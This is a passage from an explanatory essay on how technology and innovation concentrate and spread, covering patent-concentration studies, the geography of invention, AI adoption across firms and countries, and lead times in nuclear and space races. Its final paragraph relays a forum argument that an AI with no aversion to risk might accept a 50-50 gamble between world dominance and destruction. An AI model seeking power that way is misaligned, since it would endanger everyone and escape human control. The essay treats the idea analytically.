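The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that defends large companies and opposes breaking them up, rejects the claim that slower diffusion harmed the American economy. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* responds to a report in which the Economic Innovation Group makes much the same argument as Akcigit and Ates.

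ITIF accepts that the productivity gap has widened and cites the OECD growth rates for manufacturing. It argues that a wider gap is good for the economy if leaders have earned it by investing in software and research. It also argues that holding leaders back would make nobody better off, and that laggards that cannot improve should close. This is a reasonable objection to treating every gap as a problem. But the OECD study found that industries with wider gaps had weaker overall productivity, which suggests that the leaders' success does not fully explain the widening gap.

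ITIF also disputes that markets became more concentrated. Earlier studies used broad categories that grouped firms that do not compete, such as sellers of sofas and sellers of blenders. In narrowly defined American industries, ITIF found that the four largest firms' average share of sales rose only from 34.3% to 35.3% between 2002 and 2017, and that just 35 of 851 industries were highly concentrated. These findings seriously challenge accounts in which slower diffusion leads to market dominance. They are weaker evidence against the productivity gap itself, which OECD research also found in narrower industries, because a firm can become much more productive than its competitors while its share of sales barely changes.

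The disagreement over followers' motives bears most directly on the model. ITIF cites a study of 60,000 Spanish firms in which laggards invested more in new technologies despite starting from lower productivity. It adds that small firms may innovate hoping a large one will buy them. If so, falling behind discourages followers less than Akcigit and Ates assume. But followers that invest more may still fail to catch up, and a small firm that sells itself to the leader adds to the leader's capability.

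ITIF also objects that the Economic Innovation Group's statistical models show only correlation. Akcigit and Ates's model, by contrast, sets out cause and effect in detail, but it infers the most important cause, the fall in diffusion, from its effects.

### Early adoption of AI

AI could narrow the productivity gap by giving ordinary firms cheap access to skills they lack, or widen it if the best firms adopt it first. *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises* (2025) reports that large firms are well ahead so far, with 40% of those in OECD countries using AI, compared with 11.9% of small ones. Overall adoption rose from 5.6% of firms in 2020 to 14% in 2024.

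The effect of uneven adoption on productivity depends on how much each user gains. Suppose AI makes any firm that uses it 5% more productive. Average productivity would rise by 2% among large firms and 0.6% among small ones, widening the gap between them by about 1.4%. For the gap to narrow, small firms that use AI would have to gain more than 3.4 times as much from it as large ones do. They might if AI mainly supplies expertise that large firms already employ, but adoption figures don't measure how much each user gains.

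The OECD found that MFP grew fastest in 2024 in information and communication services and professional services, where AI use is especially common. It also found that MFP growth rates within the same industry had diverged between countries since 2000, most visibly in digital-intensive industries. But that divergence began long before generative AI, and industry averages do not distinguish leaders from laggards. Comparisons by firm size do not distinguish them either, since most of the variation in productivity is between firms of similar size. The adoption figures therefore suggest that the gap may widen, but they do not yet show that it has.

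*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 2,000 SMEs in 12 OECD countries. The sample was not representative, so its percentages can't be generalised to all small firms. Most of the firms used off-the-shelf products, and take-up was growing rapidly, but far fewer had securely integrated AI into their operations. The firms said that lack of time, maintenance costs and missing skills still made it hard to adopt digital tools.

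A small accountancy firm can subscribe to the same AI model on the same day as a multinational, so it may get access with almost no delay. If most of the benefit comes from the model itself, this access should help laggards catch up. If it comes from reorganising the business around the model, firms that already have good data and skilled staff are likely to gain first. Economists suspect that much the same obstacles kept laggards from benefiting fully from earlier software.

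## Who owns new inventions and where they are made

A firm can raise its productivity by inventing something or by using others' inventions well, and its accounts look much the same either way. Patents give more direct evidence about invention. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for about 20 years, in return for publishing a description of how it works. Each patent lists its owner, its inventors and the towns where they live, so economists can measure whether inventions now come from fewer firms and places than before.

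The evidence from American patents appears contradictory. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the 25 leading firms in a typical branch of computing and communications equipment obtained a shrinking share of new patents. But over much the same period, the top 1% of patent-holding firms across the economy obtained a growing share.

### What a patent count measures

A patent count leaves out every invention that its owner keeps secret. Manufacturers surveyed by Levin and colleagues said competitors could often invent around a patent, so a firm that can hide a process inside its factory may prefer not to publish it. AI developers can also hide their training methods, because customers see only the model's answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, training data or training time of several of their largest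 systems. A developer with excellent secret methods could therefore have few patents.

Some patents add little new technology. A firm can surround its main product with a "thicket" of overlapping patents, so that a competitor risks infringing one of them whatever it does. Ten such patents may represent a single invention. They raise the firm's patent count and may strengthen its hold on the market, but they don't show that it has become better at inventing.

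Patents also differ greatly in value. Ozcan and Greenstein (2016), in *Technological Leadership (de)Concentration*, cite estimates that the most valuable 10% account for as much as 80% of all patent value. Researchers usually allow for this by counting how often later patents cite each one. Older patents have had more time to be cited, so Ozcan and Greenstein compared each patent only with others from the same field and period. They classed the most-cited quarter as high-quality.

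The law on what inventors can patent has also changed, especially for software. Chattergoon and Kerr (2021), in *Winner Takes All?*, classify 2.5% of American patents applied for in 1975–1979 as software patents, compared with 49.9% of those applied for since 2015. They attribute the increase partly to the spread of software and partly to legal changes that allowed more protection for it. Much of the software of the 1970s would not have appeared in patent records, so the increase in software patents exaggerates the increase in software invention.

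It is also hard to decide which patents are for software. Chattergoon and Kerr mainly identified them by searching each patent for words such as "software". To test this method, they classified 1,559 computing and communications patents by hand. The search found 91% of the software patents, but about a fifth of the patents it selected were not for software.

### The falling share of the top 25 firms

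Ozcan and Greenstein studied 550,884 American patents in 30 classes of information and communication technology (ICT) equipment, which made up about 14% of all American patents. For each class, they made a new list every two years of the 25 firms with the most new patents. They added up those firms' shares and averaged the totals across the classes. They also measured the stock of patents still in force, reducing the weight of older patents by 15% a year.

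| Share of the top 25 firms | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All new patents | 72% | 55% |
| High-quality new patents | 86% | 62% |
| Stock of all patents | 59% | 50% |
| Stock of high-quality patents | 65% | 51% |

(The figures for new patents start in 1976 and those for stocks in 1986. The year-by-year series end in 2007.)

The stock changes more slowly because a firm keeps its old patents after it stops producing new ones. With a 15% annual reduction, a firm that obtained no more patents would still have 44% of its weighted stock after five years. Newcomers also take time to build a stock. Microsoft first appeared among the top five applicants in one of the classes in 1992, but not among the top five holders until 1995.

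The top 25 firms' share of high-quality new patents fell in 27 of the 30 classes. In optical waveguides, which guide light along a path such as a glass fibre, their share of new patents fell from around 70% to 41%. But their average share of high-quality patents reached a low of 55% in 2002–2003 and had risen to 62% by 2006–2007. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the data omit applications that the patent office approved after 2010, and 25 firms can more easily dominate a class with fewer patents.

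The size of the classes also affects the starting figures. In at least a quarter of them, the top 25 firms owned every high-quality patent from 1976–1977. Once a class has more than 25 active firms, the top 25's share has to fall below 100%, even if the leaders are inventing as much as before. Part of the decline therefore reflects industry growth rather than weaker leaders. Even so, more firms were producing inventions that others went on to cite, so the ability to invent became more widely spread.

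### Possible causes of the fall

Before the 1980s, AT&T dominated the American telephone business and bought about 90% of its equipment from its own subsidiary. After an antitrust case, it agreed in 1982 to split into a long-distance company and seven regional ones. People in the industry often credit this break-up with spreading invention to more firms.

Ozcan and Greenstein tested this by counting how many firms were responsible for at least 90% of the fall in concentration in each class. Three or fewer firms were responsible in only 3 of the 27 classes where concentration fell, and 20 or more were responsible in 11. The decline of AT&T, IBM or any other single leader therefore can't account for most of the change. AT&T's break-up could still have had an indirect effect, since the new telephone companies could buy from other suppliers, which gave many more firms a reason to invent.

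The evidence on whether new firms reduce concentration is mixed. Ozcan and Greenstein counted a firm as new if it had no earlier patents in any of the 30 patent classes. When they counted firms that had entered within the past four years, the average level of entry was associated with the top 25 firms holding a share of the high-quality patent stock about 8 percentage points lower than with no entry. When they counted only a single year's entrants, the relationship disappeared or reversed. They found little evidence that foreign firms caused the change in concentration. In the later published version, *Technological leadership (de)concentration* (2020), they conclude that new entry explains "surprisingly little" and that booms and busts in the industry were important.

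Firms that already had patents in one class and moved into another tended to increase concentration, probably because they were larger than average. This kind of entry also became less common, as did entry by new firms:

| Source of new high-quality patents | 1978–1979 | 2006–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms new to ICT equipment | 23% | 10% |
| Firms moving in from another class | 32% | 8% |
| Firms already active in the class | 45% | 82% |

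The early figures exaggerate entry because the data begin in 1976. A firm that had patents from 1970 but none from 1976 or 1977 would look new in 1978. Even so, if newcomers accounted for less of the invention by the end of the period, the share of patents that the top 25 lost probably went mostly to smaller established firms. Ozcan and Greenstein suggest that entry may have been a one-time change that was largely complete.

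**Acquisitions.** A large firm can let small companies do the inventing and then buy the successful ones. Ozcan and Greenstein examined 19,878 mergers and acquisitions and found that about one in seven involved a transfer of ICT equipment patents. By 2007, the transferred patents made up 12% of the stock of high-quality patents. If the top 25 firms in each class had acquired them all, those firms' share of the stock would have risen from 51% to 63%, still below its 1986 level of 65%. The real effect must have been smaller, since other firms were buying too. These figures exclude licences, which let a firm use an invention without owning it.

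The top 25 firms' share of the high-quality stock fell by 12 percentage points between 1987 and 2007. About 8 of those points remained unexplained after Ozcan and Greenstein accounted for the causes they could measure. Their method could not isolate changes that affected all the classes at once, such as the spread of open standards like Ethernet. These standards let customers combine equipment from different suppliers, so a small firm could sell one good component without supplying a whole network.

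### The rising share of the largest patent holders

Akcigit and Ates, whose model attributes the widening productivity gap mainly to slower diffusion, found that patenting became more concentrated across the American economy. The share of new patents registered by the 1% of patenting firms with the largest patent stocks rose from about 35% in the early 1980s to almost 50% three decades later. The share of firms patenting for the first time fell by more than half in 25 years.

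The largest holders also bought a growing share of the patents sold, from 30% in the 1980s to 55% by 2010. When small firms sold patents, the proportion that went to other small firms fell from 75% to almost 50% in two decades.

These purchases probably had a modest effect on total ownership. Ozcan and Greenstein cite an estimate that owners trade 13.5% of patents at some point. If the largest holders buy 55% of those instead of 30%, they gain a further 3.4% of all patents. This is much less than the 15-point increase in the share they register themselves, and is consistent with Ozcan and Greenstein's finding that acquisitions changed concentration little.

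Akcigit and Ates suspect that leaders were increasingly using patents to keep competitors away from their technology. They point to the share of citations that firms make to their own earlier patents, which fell until about 2000 and then began to rise. A firm that surrounds its main product with patents to block rivals would cite itself often, but so would a firm that was steadily improving its own product. A firm with more patents also has more of its own work to cite, so self-citation could rise because patents had become more concentrated, even if no firm was trying to block others.

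### Why both findings can be true

If a field grows from 1,000 firms to 10,000, its top 1% grows from 10 firms to 100, while its top 25 is still 25 firms. The shares might then change as follows:

| | Field with 1,000 firms | Field with 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 firms | 50% | 35% |
| Number of firms in the top 1% | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the top 1% | 35% | 50% |
| Average share of each firm in the top 1% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

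In this example, concentration has fallen by one measure and risen by the other. Twenty-five firms now hold the 35% in the second column, which 10 firms held before. Another 75 firms hold 15%, so the top 1% holds half the total.

Growth on this scale is realistic. Ozcan and Greenstein report that the number of firms in an average class grew by 15% every two years. At that rate, both the total number of firms and the number in the top 1% would have grown about eightfold in 30 years.

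The studies also group patents differently. Ozcan and Greenstein measured concentration within each class, while Akcigit and Ates measured it across the economy. Concentration can fall by the first measure while rising by the second. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and a different specialist holds half the patents in each, so each specialist has 5% of all patents. If one large company later holds 20% of every class and no other firm holds more, the leader's share of each class has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the largest firm's share of all patents has risen from 5% to 20%. That company would have broad capability without dominating any one technology.

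Differences in sector and period may also explain some of the contrast. Patents in ICT equipment could have become less concentrated while the other 86% of patents became more concentrated. Ozcan and Greenstein's year-by-year results end in 2007, when concentration had been rising again for several years, so the two studies may agree more about the 2000s than about the 1980s and 1990s.

Neither measure is well suited to judging whether one or two firms have a decisive lead. The 550,884 patents that Ozcan and Greenstein studied belonged to 38,359 owners, so the top 1% of owners in ICT equipment alone would be about 380 firms and other organisations. Their figures for the five largest holders are more informative. In an average class and year between 1986 and 2007, those five together held 28% of the high-quality patent stock. If patent ownership is a fair guide to capability, no firm was close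 to controlling a typical branch of the industry.

### Where inventors live

Capability can concentrate in a few cities even if many competing firms there share it. Engineers exchange tacit know-how most easily in person, and within a city they can change employers without moving house. Paunov, Guellec and colleagues (2019), in *On the Concentration of Innovation in Top Cities in the Digital Age*, cite an American estimate that the benefits of being near similar firms are a tenth as large at five miles as within one mile, and disappear beyond ten miles. A cluster of inventors may therefore help nearby followers keep up with the leader while distant followers fall behind.

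Andrews and Whalley, summarising their paper *150 Years of the Geography of Innovation* (2021), measured how unevenly American invention was distributed from 1866 to 2016. They used an index that compares each area's share of patents with its share of the population. If area *i* has a share *s* of the patents and a share *p* of the population, the index (apart from refinements) is

Σ(*sᵢ* − *pᵢ*)² / (1 − Σ*pᵢ*²).

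The index equals zero when each area's share of patents matches its share of people. A city with half the people and half the patents adds nothing to it. For four areas with equal populations and 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the patents, the index is 0.05 / 0.75, or 0.067.

Andrews and Whalley found four periods:

- From the end of the Civil War to about 1905, concentration fell. Railways and better communications were spreading, and new colleges taught practical science far from the main cities.
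- From about 1905 to 1945, it stopped falling and may have risen slightly, as large industrial firms took over more of the inventing from individuals.
- From 1945 to about 1990, it fell again. Wartime research money had gone partly to places that had not been leading centres, and many of them kept inventing.
- After about 1990, it rose rapidly for 25 years.

By the end, concentration was about as high as it had been just after the Civil War. The recent increase is therefore not unprecedented, and high concentration has been reversed before. The explanations are less certain, because many other things changed in each period. For instance, Andrews and Whalley suggest that the internet may have made meeting in person more valuable, but in the nineteenth century concentration fell as communication became cheaper.

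The leading places also changed. The six areas that made up the top 1% in 1866 all still ranked in the top seven in 1940. By 2016, however, the West Coast, above all Silicon Valley, was nearly as dominant among the leading areas as the north-east had been in 1866. An area's share of patents in 1941 predicted its share in 2016 less well than its 1866 share had predicted its 1941 share. Concentration can therefore increase even as each leading area's position becomes less secure.

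### Software and the technology centres

Chattergoon and Kerr looked more closely at the recent rise. They identified six technology centres: San Francisco (including Silicon Valley), Boston, Seattle, San Diego, Denver and Austin. They compared these with the five most populous cities in 1980: New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia and Detroit.

| Share of American patents | 1975–1979 | 2015–2019 |
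|---|---|---|
| Six technology centres | 11.3% | 34.2% |
| Five largest cities of 1980 | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Other 270 cities | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Rural areas | 11.0% | 6.1% |

San Francisco's share alone rose from 4.6% to 18.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the technology centres, because Chattergoon and Kerr chose them partly for their recent success in patents and venture capital, and places that are ahead today will usually have gained ground. But an index like the one Andrews and Whalley used, which does not depend on this choice, also rose over the same period, from 0.003 to 0.033. More than 70% of that increase came from patents moving between the technology centres and the five large cities.

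Software contributed to the shift because the technology centres' share of software patents rose from 20.2% to 45.4%, while software grew from 2.5% of all patents to half of them. The centres' share of other patents also rose, from 11.0% to 23.1%. If software had remained at 2.5% of patents, the centres would still have reached about 23.7% of the total. Roughly 12 points of their 23-point gain would therefore have happened without the growth of software patenting. The other 11 or so came from that growth, because the centres held a larger share of software patents than of other patents.

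Outside software, the technology centres gained share almost entirely at the expense of the five large cities and rural areas. The other 270 cities slightly increased their share of these patents, from 45.5% to 48.1%. Universities are part of the reason, since they can't easily move to Silicon Valley. University patents became less geographically concentrated, even in software, while companies' software patents became extremely concentrated.

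Chattergoon and Kerr concluded that invention was unlikely to become a "winner-takes-all race" between cities. Cities' shares of non-software patents had become stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. Their forecast, published in 2021 before the boom in generative AI, depends on software's share of all patents not growing. When they analysed only AI patents, they again found that patenting had shifted towards the technology centres.

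Their preliminary evidence also suggests that software invention moved to these centres mainly because new companies such as Apple and Microsoft grew there, and less because older ones such as IBM relocated. If so, new firms were displacing established leaders while invention was concentrating geographically. Invention can concentrate in one city without concentrating in one firm, though the two may be connected. In Ozcan and Greenstein's data, a class with 10 percentage points more of its patents from the ten leading metropolitan areas had a top-25 share about 3 points higher.

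### Leading cities in other countries

Patenting has become more concentrated in the leading cities internationally, though the pattern is weaker than in the United States. Paunov and colleagues used inventors' addresses to assign 1.8 million European Patent Office applications to 1,022 cities in 30 OECD countries, because the owner's address is often just a company's headquarters. Between 1995 and 2014, the top 10% of cities increased their share of applications from 61.0% to 64.5%, and the top 1% from 29.0% to 31.4%. The set of cities stayed the same, so these shares could not rise just because the top groups included more cities, as can happen when the number of firms grows.

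The leading tenth of cities increased their share of patent applications by 10.5 percentage points in the United States and 5.4 in Japan, but their share remained stable in Europe. In 2010–2014, that share was 87.9% in Japan but 37.7% in Germany, where no city had more than 4.2%. *Is innovation (increasingly) concentrated in large cities?* (Fritsch and Wyrwich, 2020) covers 14 developed countries and describes the United States and South Korea as "extreme outliers" in how far large cities dominate patenting. Foote's summary of this work, *The Ratio of Patent Filings to Population Living in Large Cities* (2020), reports that patenting in large cities relative to their population rose in the United States between 2000 and 2014 but fell in nearly all the other countries.

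Digital technology was the most concentrated field, even though digital tools make it easier to send information over long distances. On average over the two decades, the top tenth of cities produced 74.2% of applications in communications and related technology, compared with 45.0% in consumer goods. Paunov and colleagues suggest that cheap data makes skilled people more valuable, and skilled people gather in large cities. They also cite Enrico Moretti's finding that inventors produced more patents, and more highly cited ones, after moving to a larger cluster. Roche's *Inventor concentration boosts productivity* (2019) reports his finding that more than half of American inventors in three high-technology fields worked in clusters of ten cities by 2007.

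Some followers rose despite high concentration. Between 1995 and 2014, Seoul rose from 37th to 2nd among cities in the OECD study and Seattle from 34th to 9th, while Paris's share of French applications fell from 57.6% to 46.7%. Tokyo remained first throughout. The study omits China, so it misses one of the most important changes of the period. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Running on Innovation* reports that Chinese and South Korean cities had overtaken established centres in scientific publications, with Beijing in the lead. It adds that more valuable innovation tends to be more concentrated, so simple counts may understate the dominance of leading places.

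### AI patents

AI patents are highly concentrated by country. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, an account of Stanford's AI Index, reports that China received 97,990 of the AI patents granted in 2024, or 74.2%, up from under 20% a decade earlier. The United States received 15,920, or 12.1%. These two shares alone give a Herfindahl concentration index of about 5,650 out of 10,000.

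The ranking changes when researchers adjust for population or citations. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people, China 7.0 and the United States 4.7. American patents received more than half of all citations to AI patents. This suggests they are more influential on average, though citations build up over time, which favours countries that began patenting early.

Patent counts are also a poor guide to who builds the leading AI systems. China received about six AI patents for every American one in 2024, yet Stanford HAI's report counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. (The institute's web summary, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, nearly the same ratio.) Patent offices may take years to grant a patent, so the 2024 grants reflect earlier research. The largest developers have also become more secretive, and a patent would require them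 to publish their methods.

National totals are even less useful for judging whether one company will pull ahead. China's share would be 74.2% whether its 97,990 patents were split evenly among a thousand organisations or one company held half of them. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research report, similarly finds that the United States and China dominate applications for generative AI patents, but cautions that the headline numbers "require careful decomposition". A breakdown by company and by importance would be more useful for judging whether anyone has a decisive lead, though it would still miss any breakthrough that its owner chose not to patent.

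## How technologies spread between countries

China leads in AI patents but does not have the leading AI systems, and a country can make good use of technologies it has never patented. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad. How far behind they are depends on how soon a technology reaches them and how much they use it after that.

### Arrival and intensity of use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle, a cotton-spinning machine invented in 1779, to the internet, which they date to 1983. They compared 17 rich "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world.

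Historical records often don't show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from how its use grew. Use normally rises steeply after a technology arrives, then settles into slow, steady growth. Suppose two countries have the same number of telephones for the size of their economies. In one, the number is growing by 30% a year, but that rate is falling, while in the other it has grown by 3% a year for decades. The first country probably got telephones recently and will end up with many more, while the second got them long ago and uses them less intensively.

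This method assumes that use follows a curve of the same shape everywhere. Comin and Mestieri took the shape mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. When they let it vary between countries, they found no significant difference in 94% of cases. They kept the 65% of their estimates that were both plausible and precise. Some of the averages, which include the Western countries, were:

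| Technology | Year of invention | Average years from invention to arrival | Average intensity of use, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
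| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Arrival times fell everywhere, but they fell faster outside the West. According to the estimated trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. A technology invented in 1983 took about 11 years to reach a Western country and 14 to reach a non-Western one, so the gap shrank from 42 years to about 3. Comin (2016) describes the convergence as dramatic, with mobile phones and the internet reaching rich and poor countries within a very few years.

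By contrast, the gap in intensity of use widened. On the estimated trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at 55% of the Western intensity, and one invented in 1983 at 24%. These figures allow for differences in income, so the gap isn't simply a result of poorer countries having less to spend.

The trend in intensity is much looser than the trend in arrival times. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries, compared with 41% of the variation in their lags. Cars and tractors also have lower average intensities than personal computers and the internet, although they are much older. Comin and Mestieri found that a continuous decline in intensity fitted the data better than a single drop for technologies invented after about 1860. The divergence persisted when they changed their methods, at between 0.4% and 0.9% a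 year. These results are good evidence that modern technologies are used less evenly than those of the early nineteenth century, but weaker evidence that each new technology is used less evenly than the last.

### How income gaps can widen while lags shrink

Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri used a model of economic growth to estimate how much of this increase came from differences in the spread of technology.

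Before the Industrial Revolution, getting a technology late made a country only slightly poorer, because technology improved slowly. If the leaders' income grows by 0.2% a year, they are only 9% richer than a country that gets every technology 42 years later. At 2% a year, the same delay makes them 2.3 times as rich. In the model, faster progress at the frontier alone multiplied the income ratio by 2.1 by 2000, with lags and intensity of use held at their original levels.

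As adoption lags shrank, differences in how intensively countries use technologies became more important. The model implies that a country that gets technologies 3 years late and uses them at 24% of the Western intensity will eventually have about an eighth of the West's income. The delay alone would make the West 1.07 times as rich as that country, and the lower intensity alone would make it about 7.6 times as rich. A fourfold difference in intensity has such a large effect because a less productive country also buys less machinery and materials.

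When both measures followed their estimated trends, the income ratio grew 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Lags and intensity each accounted for roughly half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags helped poorer countries catch up, but the divergence in intensity more than offset this. Without the divergence in intensity, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

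The model does not explain why intensity diverged. Bad roads, restricted credit or interest groups that block a technology could all reduce its use, and some of these would make a country poorer in other ways too. The calculation also treats the 25 technologies as representative of everything invented in the period. But it shows that a technology can arrive early in a country without bringing that country much closer to the leaders.

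### AI use by country

People with an internet connection can use an AI model soon after its release, unless the developer or their government blocks access. AI therefore reached most countries almost at once, but the share of people who use it varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%, although many of the leading developers are based there.

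By the second quarter, the world figure was 18.8% of the working-age population, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives 25.9% for Colombia and 20.2% for Brazil and reports that use rose in nearly all of the 147 economies Microsoft assessed.

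Microsoft describes the gap between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South as widening. In percentage points, it is:

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Ratio | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The ratio hardly changed because use grew by about 5% in both groups. An earlier Microsoft report, *Global AI adoption in 2025*, found that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North. If that comparison is also in percentage points, it is roughly consistent with both groups growing by the same percentage, with the North starting from a level nearly twice as high.

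Microsoft estimates these shares from anonymised records of activity on its platforms, then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* adds that the figures don't yet include some newer AI services, and that Microsoft expects China's figure to rise once they are included. Other measures give very different totals. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts generative AI's reach at about 53% of the world's population.

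The figures also can't show whether countries are diverging in how intensively they use AI, as they did with earlier technologies, because someone who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as an engineer who uses AI agents all day. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in an AI economy, and finds that adoption is fastest where digital infrastructure is strongest.

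### Does national power come from invention or adoption?

When one country invents a technology and another uses it most, it is unclear which gains more power. Many scholars of international relations think great powers rise by dominating innovation in a few important new industries. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that power comes from adopting general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares the two views to a sprint and a marathon.

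A general-purpose technology can raise productivity in almost every industry, but usually only after firms have spent decades adapting their machines and methods. Ding therefore emphasises educating many ordinary engineers who can put the technology to use. A country with a few brilliant laboratories might invent more than a country with many such engineers and still grow more slowly.

One of Ding's cases is Japan. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. They had good reason to worry if leadership in new industries was enough, but Japan never overtook the United States. Ding attributes this to American firms adopting computers across more of the economy, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

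Japan's failure to overtake the United States may have had other causes. Its property and stock market bubble burst in the early 1990s, and its working-age population soon began to shrink. It also had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to overtake it in total output. Ding compares only three industrial revolutions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of adoption from other differences between the countries.

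A more basic objection is that his theory works best for technologies that rivals can obtain. No country could keep electricity to itself, so the countries that used it best had time to benefit. If the country that invents a technology can withhold it, or use it to disable its rivals within a few years, the rivals' skill at adopting technology may not help them. Nuclear weapons gave their owners enormous power without spreading through the economy.

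The American position in AI could test Ding's argument, but Microsoft's ranking doesn't settle the question because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. Ding's argument concerns how productively a whole economy uses a technology, so 31.3% of Americans using AI at work might matter more than 73.3% of another population using it mostly for messages and homework.

### Races for strategic technologies

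Owners of military technologies have strong reasons to keep them from their rivals, so ordinary trade is a poor guide to how fast they spread. Bostrom's examples of leads lasting from a few months to a few years come from races for nuclear weapons, missiles and spaceflight. The first three countries to succeed in these races were:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag of the second | Third | Lag of the third |
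|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Britain, 1952 | 7 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 | 5 years |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months | China, 1980 | 23 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 | 8 years |
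| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks | China, 2003 | 42 years |
| Missile with independently aimed warheads, deployment | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years | France, 1985 | 15 years |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as matching the leader. The Soviet device of 1953 was far less powerful than the American one and used a different design. The Soviet Union first tested a comparable design in 1955, so the lag by that measure was three years. The first American in space flew for 15 minutes and did not orbit the Earth. An American first did so ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut.

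The second country was never more than about five years behind the first, while the third was often decades behind. But both superpowers succeeded in developing every technology in this list. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon but gave up in the 1970s, and no other country has done so since the first American landing in 1969. The United States had stealth aircraft in service from 1983, and no rival did until China in 2017. A fair sample of strategic technologies would therefore include some very long lags.

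### Spying, secrecy and cost

The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a leader trying to keep its technology secret. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientists in many countries knew in advance that such a weapon might have tremendous implications. The United States could hide its methods, but not the possibility of a bomb. After August 1945, everyone also knew that a bomb would work, and the American government had published a general account of how its scientists made one.

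Soviet spies supplied much of what was still secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed on its design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, the lag would have been five or six years without it.

The Soviet project still took four years because, even with a design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium on an industrial scale. The American project had also spent most of its money on producing material for the bomb. More than four-fifths of its roughly $2 billion went to the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

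Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had many of the secrets without spying. The United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, and Britain, short of money after the war, did not test a bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union made the bomb a higher priority and tested one three years earlier.

Germany had an earlier start than either. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but in 1942 the government decided against a full-scale bomb project. A country may fall behind because its leaders think the technology isn't worth the cost or won't be ready in time. Secrecy can make this mistake more likely by hiding how close the leading country is to succeeding.

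### Why a lead of years did not bring world control

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, longer than most of the AI leads that worry people. In the discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–1942. Lumifer thought that losing a few more cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

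The United States also had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948, and would have had to deliver them in slow, propeller-driven aircraft against jet fighters. It was several years ahead in a single weapon, whereas Kokotajlo's comparison of armies 30 years apart gives the leader an advantage in almost everything. The United States couldn't have used bombs to occupy a country or find a hidden weapons laboratory. To keep its monopoly, it would have had to stop Soviet scientists from working on a bomb for as long as it wanted to stay in control.

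Political choices also mattered. Larks, another participant in the discussion, argued that the United States would have refused a 50-50 gamble between world dominance and destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. The American decision is therefore a weaker guide to what a different kind of actor would do.
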